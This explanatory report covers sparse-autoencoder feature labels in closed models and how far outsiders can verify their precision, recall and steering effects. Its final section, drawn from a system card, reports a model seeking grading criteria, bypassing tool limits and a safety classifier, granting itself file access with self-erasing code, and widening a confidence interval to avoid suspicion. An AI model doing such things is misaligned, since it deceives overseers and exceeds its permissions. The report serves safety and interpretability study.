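# Can outsiders check the feature labels that AI developers publish for closed models?

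## What a feature label is and what it claims

A feature label is a short description of what one pattern inside an AI model stands for, such as "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, now produce millions of these labels, mostly by having other AI models write them. Some of the patterns come from closed models, whose internals only the developer can inspect. Anthropic has published labelled patterns from one of its Claude models, and OpenAI has run the same kind of analysis on GPT-4. Other patterns come from open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, run and inspect.

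Someone reading a feature label for a closed model sees the label's wording and any examples the developer published with it. How much these help in checking the label depends on what it claims, and to understand the claim, the reader needs to know what kind of thing the label describes.

### From activations to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers and at each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations at that layer, and each one comes from a single unit called a neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers who have the network can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the result on any input. They still have to work out what the numbers mean.

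A single neuron in a language model often doesn't stand for any one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts appear in any one passage, the model can represent each concept with its own direction, with only a little interference. Each concept then involves many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

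Crowding may not be the only cause of ambiguous neurons. The same researchers describe a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is on in only one situation and about 0.7 if it is on in two. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even where nothing forces situations to share a neuron.

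If concepts lie along directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used one on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the equations below are theirs in lighter notation. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector of one token at one layer, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

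$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

$\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of $D$ weights that belongs to feature $i$, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when the activation vector points the same way. The bias $a_i$ shifts the result up or down. ReLU turns anything below zero into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

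$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of } \Big[\, |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda \,\big(f_1 |\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2 |\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F |\mathbf{d}_F|\big) \Big]$$

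The mean runs over all the training activations, and vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. (Without the length factor, training could shrink every strength and stretch every direction to match, and so dodge the penalty.)

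For example, if the activation vector is (3, 4) and the available directions are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1, the decoder can rebuild the vector exactly with the first direction at strength 5, or with the other two at strengths 3 and 4. The error is zero either way, but the penalty is 5λ with one feature and 7λ with two, so training favors the single feature. Over billions of activations, the penalty leads to few features being active at a time. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, fewer than 300 were active per token on average, out of as many as 34 million. The fit is approximate, since those autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and whatever they missed belongs to no feature and has no label.

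The set of features an autoencoder learns is called its dictionary, and researchers choose how many features it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. The size affects which features there are to label. For example, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

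### How a label gets written

The loss has no term for words, concepts or the model's later output, so training produces only numbered directions, and somebody has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. The straightforward way is to run a lot of text through the model, find the passages where a feature is strongest, and look for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which most people would readily label "typos".

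Nobody can label a hundred thousand features by hand, let alone millions. Automated labelling goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. To score each explanation, GPT-4 used it alone to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some test passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

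In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a version of automated labeling for sparse autoencoders that is fairly typical of later practice. They record a feature's strength over 10 million tokens of text. They pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active, mark the active tokens and their strengths, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description. To test the description, they give it to a scoring model with a mix of new passages, and the model has to identify those on which the feature is active. At their prices, labels for a million features cost about $200.

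A label depends a good deal on which passages go into the prompt. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be crisp and fit those examples well, but miss much of what the feature does at lower strengths. Labels written from examples across the whole range can be so broad that they hardly mean anything. The label can also depend on which model writes it. On Neuronpedia, a public site with a page for each feature of many open models, GPT-4o-mini writes the default labels, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026), and users can also get labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

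Kim and colleagues object that this is a closed loop, because language models both write and grade the labels, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. Explainers often contradict one another about the same feature. Kim and colleagues propose treating several models as independent annotators and sending disagreements to a human, though they concede that models can agree because they share a bias.

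### Three claims in one label

A reader who sees the label "Golden Gate Bridge" will probably assume that the feature is active when the text concerns the bridge and inactive otherwise, and that the model makes some use of it when writing about the bridge. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made this reading testable in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They interpret an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on "all and only" the inputs that fit the description and, separately, as the claim that the concept affects the model's output through that neuron. "All" and "only" can fail independently, so there are three claims to test.

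Before anyone can test a label, someone has to decide what it covers. Huang and colleagues write that "the explanations often need their own explanations". Their example is the label "years between 2000 and 2003". English speakers disagree about whether this includes 2000 and 2003.

The "only" part is precision, the share of a feature's activations on which the labelled concept is present. Anthropic's papers call it specificity. To measure it, researchers sample at random from all the feature's activations, weak and strong, and have a judge decide whether the concept is present in each. The clearest example is the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues, because Arabic letters occupy known ranges of Unicode and a computer can do most of the judging. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the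 feature was barely active and 98% where its strength was above 5. The pattern does not seem limited to Arabic. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also found the strongest activations the easiest to interpret, in tests that used no labels. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a less formal example of low precision, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that turned out to be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection.

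An abstract concept can't be checked against an alphabet, as a script can. Templeton and colleagues say that their earlier technique does not carry over to abstract features, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages fit the concept. An outsider can reread the published passages and disagree with the ratings. But for a closed model, an outsider can't draw a new sample, most importantly of passages that activate the feature weakly, or confirm that the developer drew the published sample at random.

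Recall, which covers the "all" part, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. Anthropic calls this sensitivity. Huang and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they grade the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, while this report grades the neuron or feature as a detector of the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the words as this report does, on artificial data where the researchers planted the concepts and so know where each one is. A test of recall has to start with text that someone chose because it contains the concept, without consulting the feature, and only then measure the feature's strength.

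Displayed examples can't show how often a feature misses the thing its label describes, because they are all passages where the feature was active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make this point in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new passages similar to the displayed ones, and found that the feature was often inactive on them. The Arabic feature also misses cases. In one set of random passages, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in those places.

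The usual scores do little to expose low recall. Huang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of the label "years 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that is active only on "2000". OpenAI's 2023 score used five top-activating passages and five random ones, so this mistake lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar real case, in which the label "stop" scored highly for a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The method in *SAEBench* (2025) has the same weakness. It tests each label on 14 sequences: two from among the most strongly activating, two sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten random. The ten random sequences will rarely contain an uncommon concept that the feature misses.

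Templeton and colleagues report that they found recall hard to quantify rigorously, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. An outsider could write the test passages as well as anyone, but checking whether the feature was active on them requires the activations, which only the developer has for a closed model.

The remaining, causal claim is that changing the feature changes the output in the way the label suggests. Neither precision nor recall can establish this. OpenAI's researchers gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might raise the odds that the next word begins with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the list of passages on which it is active would be the same in both cases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that the encoder weights determine what activates a feature,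 while the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the model's computation. A label written from activating text reflects only the encoder. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

The test is steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's strength while the model runs and watching the output. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Liu and Deng instead set a feature to zero on a passage where it is active and leave everything else alone, so any change downstream must come from that feature. Because a strong enough intervention will make almost any model fall into some recognisable repetitive pattern, Paulo and colleagues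 compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's predictions. An outsider with an ordinary chat window can read the steering transcripts that a developer chose to publish, but cannot repeat the run, try a weaker setting, or steer an unrelated feature for comparison.

### What twenty good examples establish

Suppose a developer's page displays 20 passages drawn independently and at random from those that activate a feature, and all 20 fit the label. If the label's precision, meaning the share of activations that fit it, is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{20}$, which drops to 5% when $p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on precision is therefore about 86%, so as many as one activation in seven could still not fit the label.

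That is the generous reading, because it treats the passages as random draws, but developers usually lead with the strongest examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the passages printed for each feature come from its top 20 activations, and a larger random set is behind a link. Since the top 20 are the most extreme cases, the 86% applies at best to activations of about that strength. For the Arabic feature, 20 passages drawn at random from the range where its precision is 98% would all fit the label about 67% of the time, compared with about 1.5% of the time if they were drawn from all its activations, where precision is 81%.

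Recall can be poor for a reason that no display of examples could reveal. Say the concept occurs on 1 token in 10,000 and the feature is active on 1 in 100,000. In 10 million tokens that makes 1,000 occurrences of the concept and 100 activations. Even if every activation lands on the concept, the feature has caught 100 of 1,000, and recall cannot exceed 10%. In general,

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{rate at which the feature is active}}{\text{rate at which the concept occurs}}$$

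with both rates measured on the same text. Features this rare are nothing unusual. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, or 1 in 50,000 (the share fell to 15% on text closer to what the autoencoder had trained on).

A label can still be useful if its recall is at most 10%. Sibling features may cover the other 90% of cases, as with the Arabic prefix, and someone who only wants to know what it means when this feature activates needs precision, not recall. But if someone infers that the model is not deceiving anyone because a feature labeled "deception" is inactive, that inference depends entirely on recall.

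Outsiders can test little of this, and people who have considered the problem hold four views. Some think the developer's published examples, scores and steering results deserve trust until somebody finds a fault in them. Others say a label is checked only once independent researchers can write and test their own label for the feature, which confines real checks to open models. A third group would judge a label by whether it predicts what the model does, since anyone can observe behaviour without access to the activations. A fourth would give outsiders access to the developer's internal models under an agreement.

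## The case for provisional trust in the developer's published evidence

Most people who read about a scientific result can't repeat the experiment. Only CERN can run the Large Hadron Collider, but physicists elsewhere don't dismiss its papers because of this. They look at how the researchers took the measurements and which other explanations remain, then decide how far to believe the result. The argument for provisional trust is that outsiders can judge a developer's evidence about a closed model the same way. Only Anthropic can record activations inside Claude, so outsiders either weigh what it publishes or have no way to see Claude's features.

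Provisional trust requires a developer to describe its tests in enough detail for a reader to spot a mistake. The reader should believe each claim only as far as its own test supports it. A good result on precision, for example, is not evidence of good recall. The comparison with physics is also too generous to developers in one respect, because separate teams operate the collider's two large general-purpose detectors and check each other's discoveries, and no second team does this for Claude.

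### The founding case

The founding case dates from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features (the 1M, 4M and 34M dictionaries). Outsiders know from the researchers' own report how many of these features were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up about 2% of the 1M dictionary, 35% of the 4M and 65% of the 34M, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features.

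For their most detailed tests, the researchers picked four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose features that were easy to interpret so that automated rating would be more reliable, and they don't present the four as typical. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Claude model than the one being studied, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the highlighted text, and a 2 that it fitted that text loosely or fitted the words around it. A 1 meant that the label was only vaguely related to the highlighted text or related to some other part of the passage, and a 0 that it was irrelevant to the whole passage. The ratings therefore came from the developer's own model, though the researchers checked a number of them by hand.

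Opus judged the text behind strong activations highly consistent with the labels, but the scores fell as activations weakened. For the bridge feature, the weaker activations include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. The researchers suggest that weak activation may reflect the model's low confidence that the concept is present, or that the feature may respond faintly to related ideas. The autoencoder may also separate features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. They don't know which explanation is right, and only the last would be a fault in the label.

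"Scaling Monosemanticity" treats weak activations as a minor concern because it holds that the largest activations affect behaviour most. The paper's own data gives some reason to doubt this. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a "California" feature was among the five that mattered most to the answer "Sacramento", but it was only the 97th most active feature on the prompt. Across the two prompts analysed, a feature's strength had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the effect of switching it off. This correlation compares different features, not weak and strong activations of the same feature, so it doesn't refute the paper's claim, but it does make strength a poor guide to which features matter.

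The developer has very little evidence on recall, and admits it. As a basic check, it ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature was strongly active each time, and on average more active than any other feature. The developer prints six examples. If these were six random mentions of the bridge, they would rule out recall below about 61% at the usual 95% level, since $0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61$. But the opening of an encyclopaedia article is about as central a mention as one could find, so this figure can't be extended to passing or indirect references.

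The steering evidence is better than its most famous example, the bridge feature that Anthropic also let the public try as "Golden Gate Claude". A more careful case concerns errors in code. The researchers noticed a feature that became active when a Python function contained the misspelt variable "rihgt". They then tried to break the narrower labels that would also have fitted:

- If the feature were specific to Python, it should have been inactive on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but it was active on both.
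- If it stood for typos in general, it should have been active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, and it wasn't.
- If it stood for typos in code, it should have ignored division by zero and invalid function inputs, and it was active on those too.

The researchers then steered the model by setting the feature to three times its highest observed value, and the model responded to correct code with an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set the feature to minus five times that value, the model read buggy code and gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The label therefore held up against alternatives and predicted the effect of steering in both directions. The researchers don't claim that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other features are also involved.

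Nearly all the developer's steering results share a limitation. To get interesting behaviour, the researchers typically had to push a feature outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. At around 100 times that range's maximum, the model produces nonsense. The results show what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what that direction does at everyday strengths.

### Two public browsers

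Anthropic published a feature browser with the paper. Readers can look up a feature by number and see text that activates it. The text comes from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and includes none of the chat-style data Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may therefore be a poor guide to features mainly about conversations between a user and an assistant.

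The browser shows weak activations as well as strong ones, which helps with precision, but it samples them in a way that hides how common they are. It divides the range between zero and the feature's maximum into equal bands and draws random examples from each. Overall precision is a weighted average,

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

where $p_k$ is the precision in band $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of all the feature's activations that fall in that band. A reader can estimate each $p_k$ from the examples but can't estimate the weights. Suppose precision is 95% in the upper half of the range and 30% in the lower half. If the activations divide evenly between the halves, overall precision is about 63%. If only 2% of them are in the upper half, it's about 31%, and the displayed examples could look the same.

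OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) followed about two weeks later and announced 16 million features, which the company called "oft-interpretable". The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reports that the autoencoder was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. OpenAI released its code and its autoencoders for open models. For GPT-4, it gave outsiders a web viewer that shows 65,536 features, about 0.4% of the total, and their activations on a public text corpus.

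Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, notes that the viewer's home page highlights some interesting features. A reader who wants a less flattering sample can pick others from the 65,536, and OpenAI didn't have to make that possible. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* reported that many of the features were hard to understand or were active on text unrelated to their supposed concept. OpenAI's work gives the method some support, because a second company got the same kind of result from a different model. It doesn't support any particular label on Claude, because OpenAI, like everyone else outside Anthropic, couldn't see Claude's activations.

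### The October 2024 steering study

The first steering results were mostly single transcripts. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* measured the effects of 29 features from the 34M dictionary related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at strengths between −20 and 20 and had Claude 3 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions, with ten samples per question. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge. A third, BBQ, measured nine kinds of social bias, and other questions covered stances on abortion and immigration. The model kept most of its ability at strengths between −5 and 5, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside that range, so the researchers looked for each feature's effects within it.

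Many effects matched what a reader would expect from the labels. Turning up the feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up the one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. Other effects were unexpected, such as a 21.6% rise in anti-immigration answers when the anti-abortion feature was turned up. In the study's appendix, Durmus and colleagues (2024) list only one feature about immigration, with a label about foreigners taking jobs from native workers. Turning this feature up raised anti-immigration answers by just 3.9%.

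The feature labelled "gender bias awareness" is especially useful here because it also appears in the May paper, under the same number. In May the researchers turned it up and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Claude chose "she" and remarked that women had historically dominated the profession, which seemed to fit the label. In October, moving the same feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. Nobody would expect an effect on age bias from the label, and a reader might have guessed that more "awareness" of gender bias would reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender. It also concedes that the labels, which were based only on the text that activates each feature, may be inaccurate and don't necessarily show which way a feature pushes the model's answers.

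An unexpected effect doesn't always mean a bad label, though. Durmus and colleagues also tried plain instructions in place of steering. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. It seems to associate the two issues even without steering, so an accurately labelled abortion feature could still change its answers about immigration. The pattern isn't consistent, since an instruction to support abortion rights *strongly* gave 41%. Outside researchers made similar observations about steering an open model, Phi-3 Mini, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

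This study supports the trusting view about as well as any evidence could, since Anthropic tested one of its own showcase features more strictly and published a result that made the label look worse. It also shows that the trust should have been narrow, because a reader in June 2024 had grounds to believe that the gender feature affected what Claude wrote about gender, but not that it affected nothing else.

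### Starting from the label

With a sparse autoencoder, the direction comes first and someone labels it afterwards. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead started with the names of emotions and derived a direction for each from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories about characters who feel it. The prompt for the stories prohibited the emotion word and its synonyms. In one story for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest.

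This removes some of the doubt about labels, because nobody searched through millions of directions for one that happened to look like desperation. Recall also becomes easier to study, because the researchers start with text written to contain the concept. They still have to test the direction on text other than the stories they used to build it, and they report that the directions generalise across contexts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on language models and Aristotle's idea of character, summarises the other findings. Directions for related emotions are similar to one another, and the main differences between directions roughly follow how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering along the directions changes the model's stated preferences and how often it misbehaves.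 The paper trusts these results provisionally, treating them as the strongest current evidence on the subject and building on them, while insisting that they concern emotion *concepts* and not complete artificial emotions.

Even when the label is chosen first, the stories may have more in common than the emotion. A story about a desperate man will contain words like "arrest" and "alone" whether or not the model has any concept of desperation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests this with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averages of these vectors also identified the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion. Vectors for the emotion words alone achieved most of this performance. Directions built from whole stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher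 in AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a story with the emotion above one without it.

So a table of word vectors could also have supplied a good part of the evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts. The critics' test doesn't affect the steering results, because such a table has no behaviour to steer. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so the test is evidence about the procedure, not about Claude's response to the same text. The critics could run it because Anthropic had published the procedure and an example story, and they didn't need access to Claude's activations.

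### What a reader found in the published pages

Outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal from even less. Soon after the May 2024 paper came out, an outside researcher posted notes on it to an online forum, using only its charts and tables. He pointed out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was irrelevant to the bridge. The label describes the feature's strongest activations, but most of its activations are not near that strength. He also asked Anthropic to add to the browser the share of activations in each band, which is the missing weight in the formula above.

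He then checked whether a second dictionary contained the same features as the first. An appendix to the paper lists features that might matter for safety, 22 from the 1M dictionary and 68 from the 34M. He looked among the 68 for an entry related to each of the 22, and by his count found one for 7 of them. Since the larger dictionary has so many more features, he took this as evidence that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set, and worried that finding an important feature might depend on luck in training.

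The count can't support that much, because it compares two incomplete lists. Another reader made this objection at once, and he granted that it was plausible. The published material supports it. All 11 entries under "dangers of artificial intelligence" come from the 34M dictionary, but elsewhere in the paper Templeton and colleagues show a 1M feature labelled as an AI that becomes self-aware, transcends human control and threatens humanity. The list includes a closely matching 34M feature, for an AI that achieves sentience and revolts, but the recount couldn't include the pair because the 1M feature isn't listed. The October study is stronger evidence, because only four of its 29 features appear in the May appendix. The other 25 include "Racism, discrimination, offense" and "Hate/discrimination against ethnic/religious groups", which would have fitted easily under the appendix's headings.

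The paper also contains some evidence against the pessimistic reading. The researchers took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had their own feature. Larger dictionaries tended to include rarer names. If that holds generally, a concept common enough for the 1M dictionary will usually be in the 34M dictionary too, perhaps split among several narrower features with different labels. But concepts like "betrayal" and "sensing a hidden meaning" are quite different from names like "beryllium", and nobody has published the same test for concepts of that kind.

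The recount shows that a reader can't tell from the published lists whether a safety-relevant feature reappears in a different dictionary. To find out, someone would have to search the whole 34M dictionary for directions close to each of the 22 features and for features active on the same text. Anthropic could do this with data it already had.

### Who picks the features

One objection is that developers choose what to show. Templeton and colleagues found most of their safety-relevant features by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which features were most active on it. They often discarded features that were also active on unrelated prompts. With about 12 million working features to search, this was bound to find some good ones. Even if only 1% had accurate labels, that would leave 120,000 to choose from, and the appendix lists 90 in total.

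A defender can answer that selection matters only for some claims. One well-tested example is enough to show that Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge, however the researchers found it. Selection would undermine a claim about features in general, but for that claim the researchers took a random sample of 100 features and 100 neurons. They had Claude 3 Opus explain each one and then use the explanation to predict activations it hadn't seen. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features. This shows that features are easier to explain than neurons, though that doesn't seem a very high standard, given the neuron that is active on both Korean text and HTTP requests.

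The reply is convincing for precision but much less so for steering. A researcher who tries many features at many strengths and publishes only the best transcript will make steering look more reliable than it is. The May paper sometimes gives readers enough information to correct for this. Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to steering with directions found more simply, from one or two example prompts. In seven cases, the simpler directions worked about as well in two and failed in five. The researchers disclose that they chose cases in which steering with features already worked, so readers know to discount the result. The October study goes further by reporting results for all 29 features in a fixed set. But for the features most relevant to safety, such as the "secrecy" feature that led Claude to plan a lie to the user, the May paper does not report how many features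 or strengths the researchers tried without success.

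## Feature labels as safety evidence in system cards

The features in the May 2024 paper were research findings about a model that customers were already using. By April 2026, similar labels had appeared in system cards, which developers publish with new models to report their tests and explain their release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relies on such labels at some length, describing features for "strategic manipulation" and concealment that were active while the model broke rules.

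Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking skills, which the company measured without using the feature labels. The labels are among the many kinds of evidence in the system card's alignment assessment, which covers how far the model behaves as its developer intends. In that assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but that the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

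### How Anthropic found and used the features

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training (the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant). The card's white-box section, which covers the model's internals, gives neither the size of the autoencoder's feature dictionary nor the share of the activations it accounts for. Anthropic had published both for Claude 3 Sonnet.

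The researchers started with a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for each concept, and the researchers used these to find matching features in the dictionary. They then added features that stood out to them in individual transcripts. The card doesn't specify which method they used to find the "strategic manipulation" feature, or who worded its label.

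As with the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers started with a concept, but here they had to choose from the features already in the dictionary instead of computing a new direction. The feature that best matched "deception" might still match it only loosely, or might respond to some other difference between the paired texts.

After choosing the features, Anthropic sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and recorded the features' highest activations on each. It flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. After another filter for notable or concerning behaviour, people read the worst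 groups.

The need to remove those groups shows a limit of the labels. If a "deception" feature is active when the model merely reads about deception, its label names a subject, which can come up whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. A reader can't tell from the activation alone which is happening, so the filter has to determine that from the transcript.

### What a 99th-percentile cut lets through

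The card implies a separate cut for each feature, but doesn't state this outright or give the number of features. Suppose there were 20, each exceeding its cut on 1% of ordinary transcripts, independently of the others. The share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. With 100 features it would be 63%. Real features overlap, because a transcript that activates one feature about secrecy will often activate another, and this brings the share down. If all 20 always exceeded their cuts together, it would be just 1%.

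Transcript length has the opposite effect, because a longer transcript gives each feature more chances to reach a high maximum. If a transcript amounts to ten independent stretches of text, each as long as a calibration transcript, a single feature would flag it nearly 10% of the time. Whether this happened depends on the calibration set, which the card doesn't describe.

Suppose the company samples 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them contain misconduct, and the 20 features have nothing to do with misconduct. The features would still flag about 1,800 transcripts by chance, including 18 with misconduct. The filters would discard most of the other flagged transcripts, and the people reviewing what remained would find 18 bad transcripts, each flagged by a feature with a worrying name. So misconduct among the flagged transcripts is weak evidence for the labels unless readers also know how common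 it is among the unflagged ones. Anthropic doesn't report that comparison.

The published episodes are better evidence than this worst case, because a feature with a fitting label is active at the step where the model shows the behaviour in question. Random flags would seldom match the behaviour this closely. But readers don't know how many flagged transcripts lacked such a match, and the filtering favoured those that had one.

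### What the episodes add

The card presents three of the many episodes from this pipeline. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score. Features labelled "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" were active while the model worked around the limits of its browser tools to run commands. In the third episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it was considering emptying them.

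Anthropic takes the last label almost literally. It worries about training a model to ignore a restriction when the model internally represents ignoring it as morally wrong. Elsewhere the company interprets its labels more cautiously. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned neither.

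Anthropic compared these features with descriptions from an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe an activation vector in words. The verbalizer is one half of the "natural language autoencoder" that *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a month later. The descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, and didn't show that the model considered it wrong. The same caution applies to the guilt feature, which might show only that guilt was somehow relevant to emptying the files.

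The concealment labels matter most in two cover-ups, both from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it gave itself access by inserting code into a configuration file, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally found the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer but widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features for strategic manipulation were active both times, along with others for concealment or avoiding suspicion. The model's text also suggested concealment. In the first case it called its plan "sneaky", and in the second it wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

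In the second cover-up, no concerning feature was active when the model wrote the database query that exposed the answer, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the exposure was an accident. In another case, the model deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader. Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader and suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one. Either inference may be right, but the first depends on good recall, for which the card gives no figures, and the second assumes that the dictionary is missing a feature.

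### The steering tests

Anthropic ran a proper steering test on one labelled feature, "unsafe and risky code". It took a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials, turned the feature up and down, and resampled the model's next steps. The model searched less in both cases. It pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was turned down, and flagged the task as unsafe and refused when it was turned up. The feature is clearly related to risky behaviour, but a reader who knew only the label would probably have expected turning it up to make the model more reckless.

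The company suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative connotation, and that the connotation triggers refusal once it is strong enough. It reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful" among the top three. The cosine similarity for those three is only 0.13, so each direction accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The explanation is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. If the explanation is right, high activation of the feature could sometimes precede a refusal, which would make the feature harder to use as an alarm.

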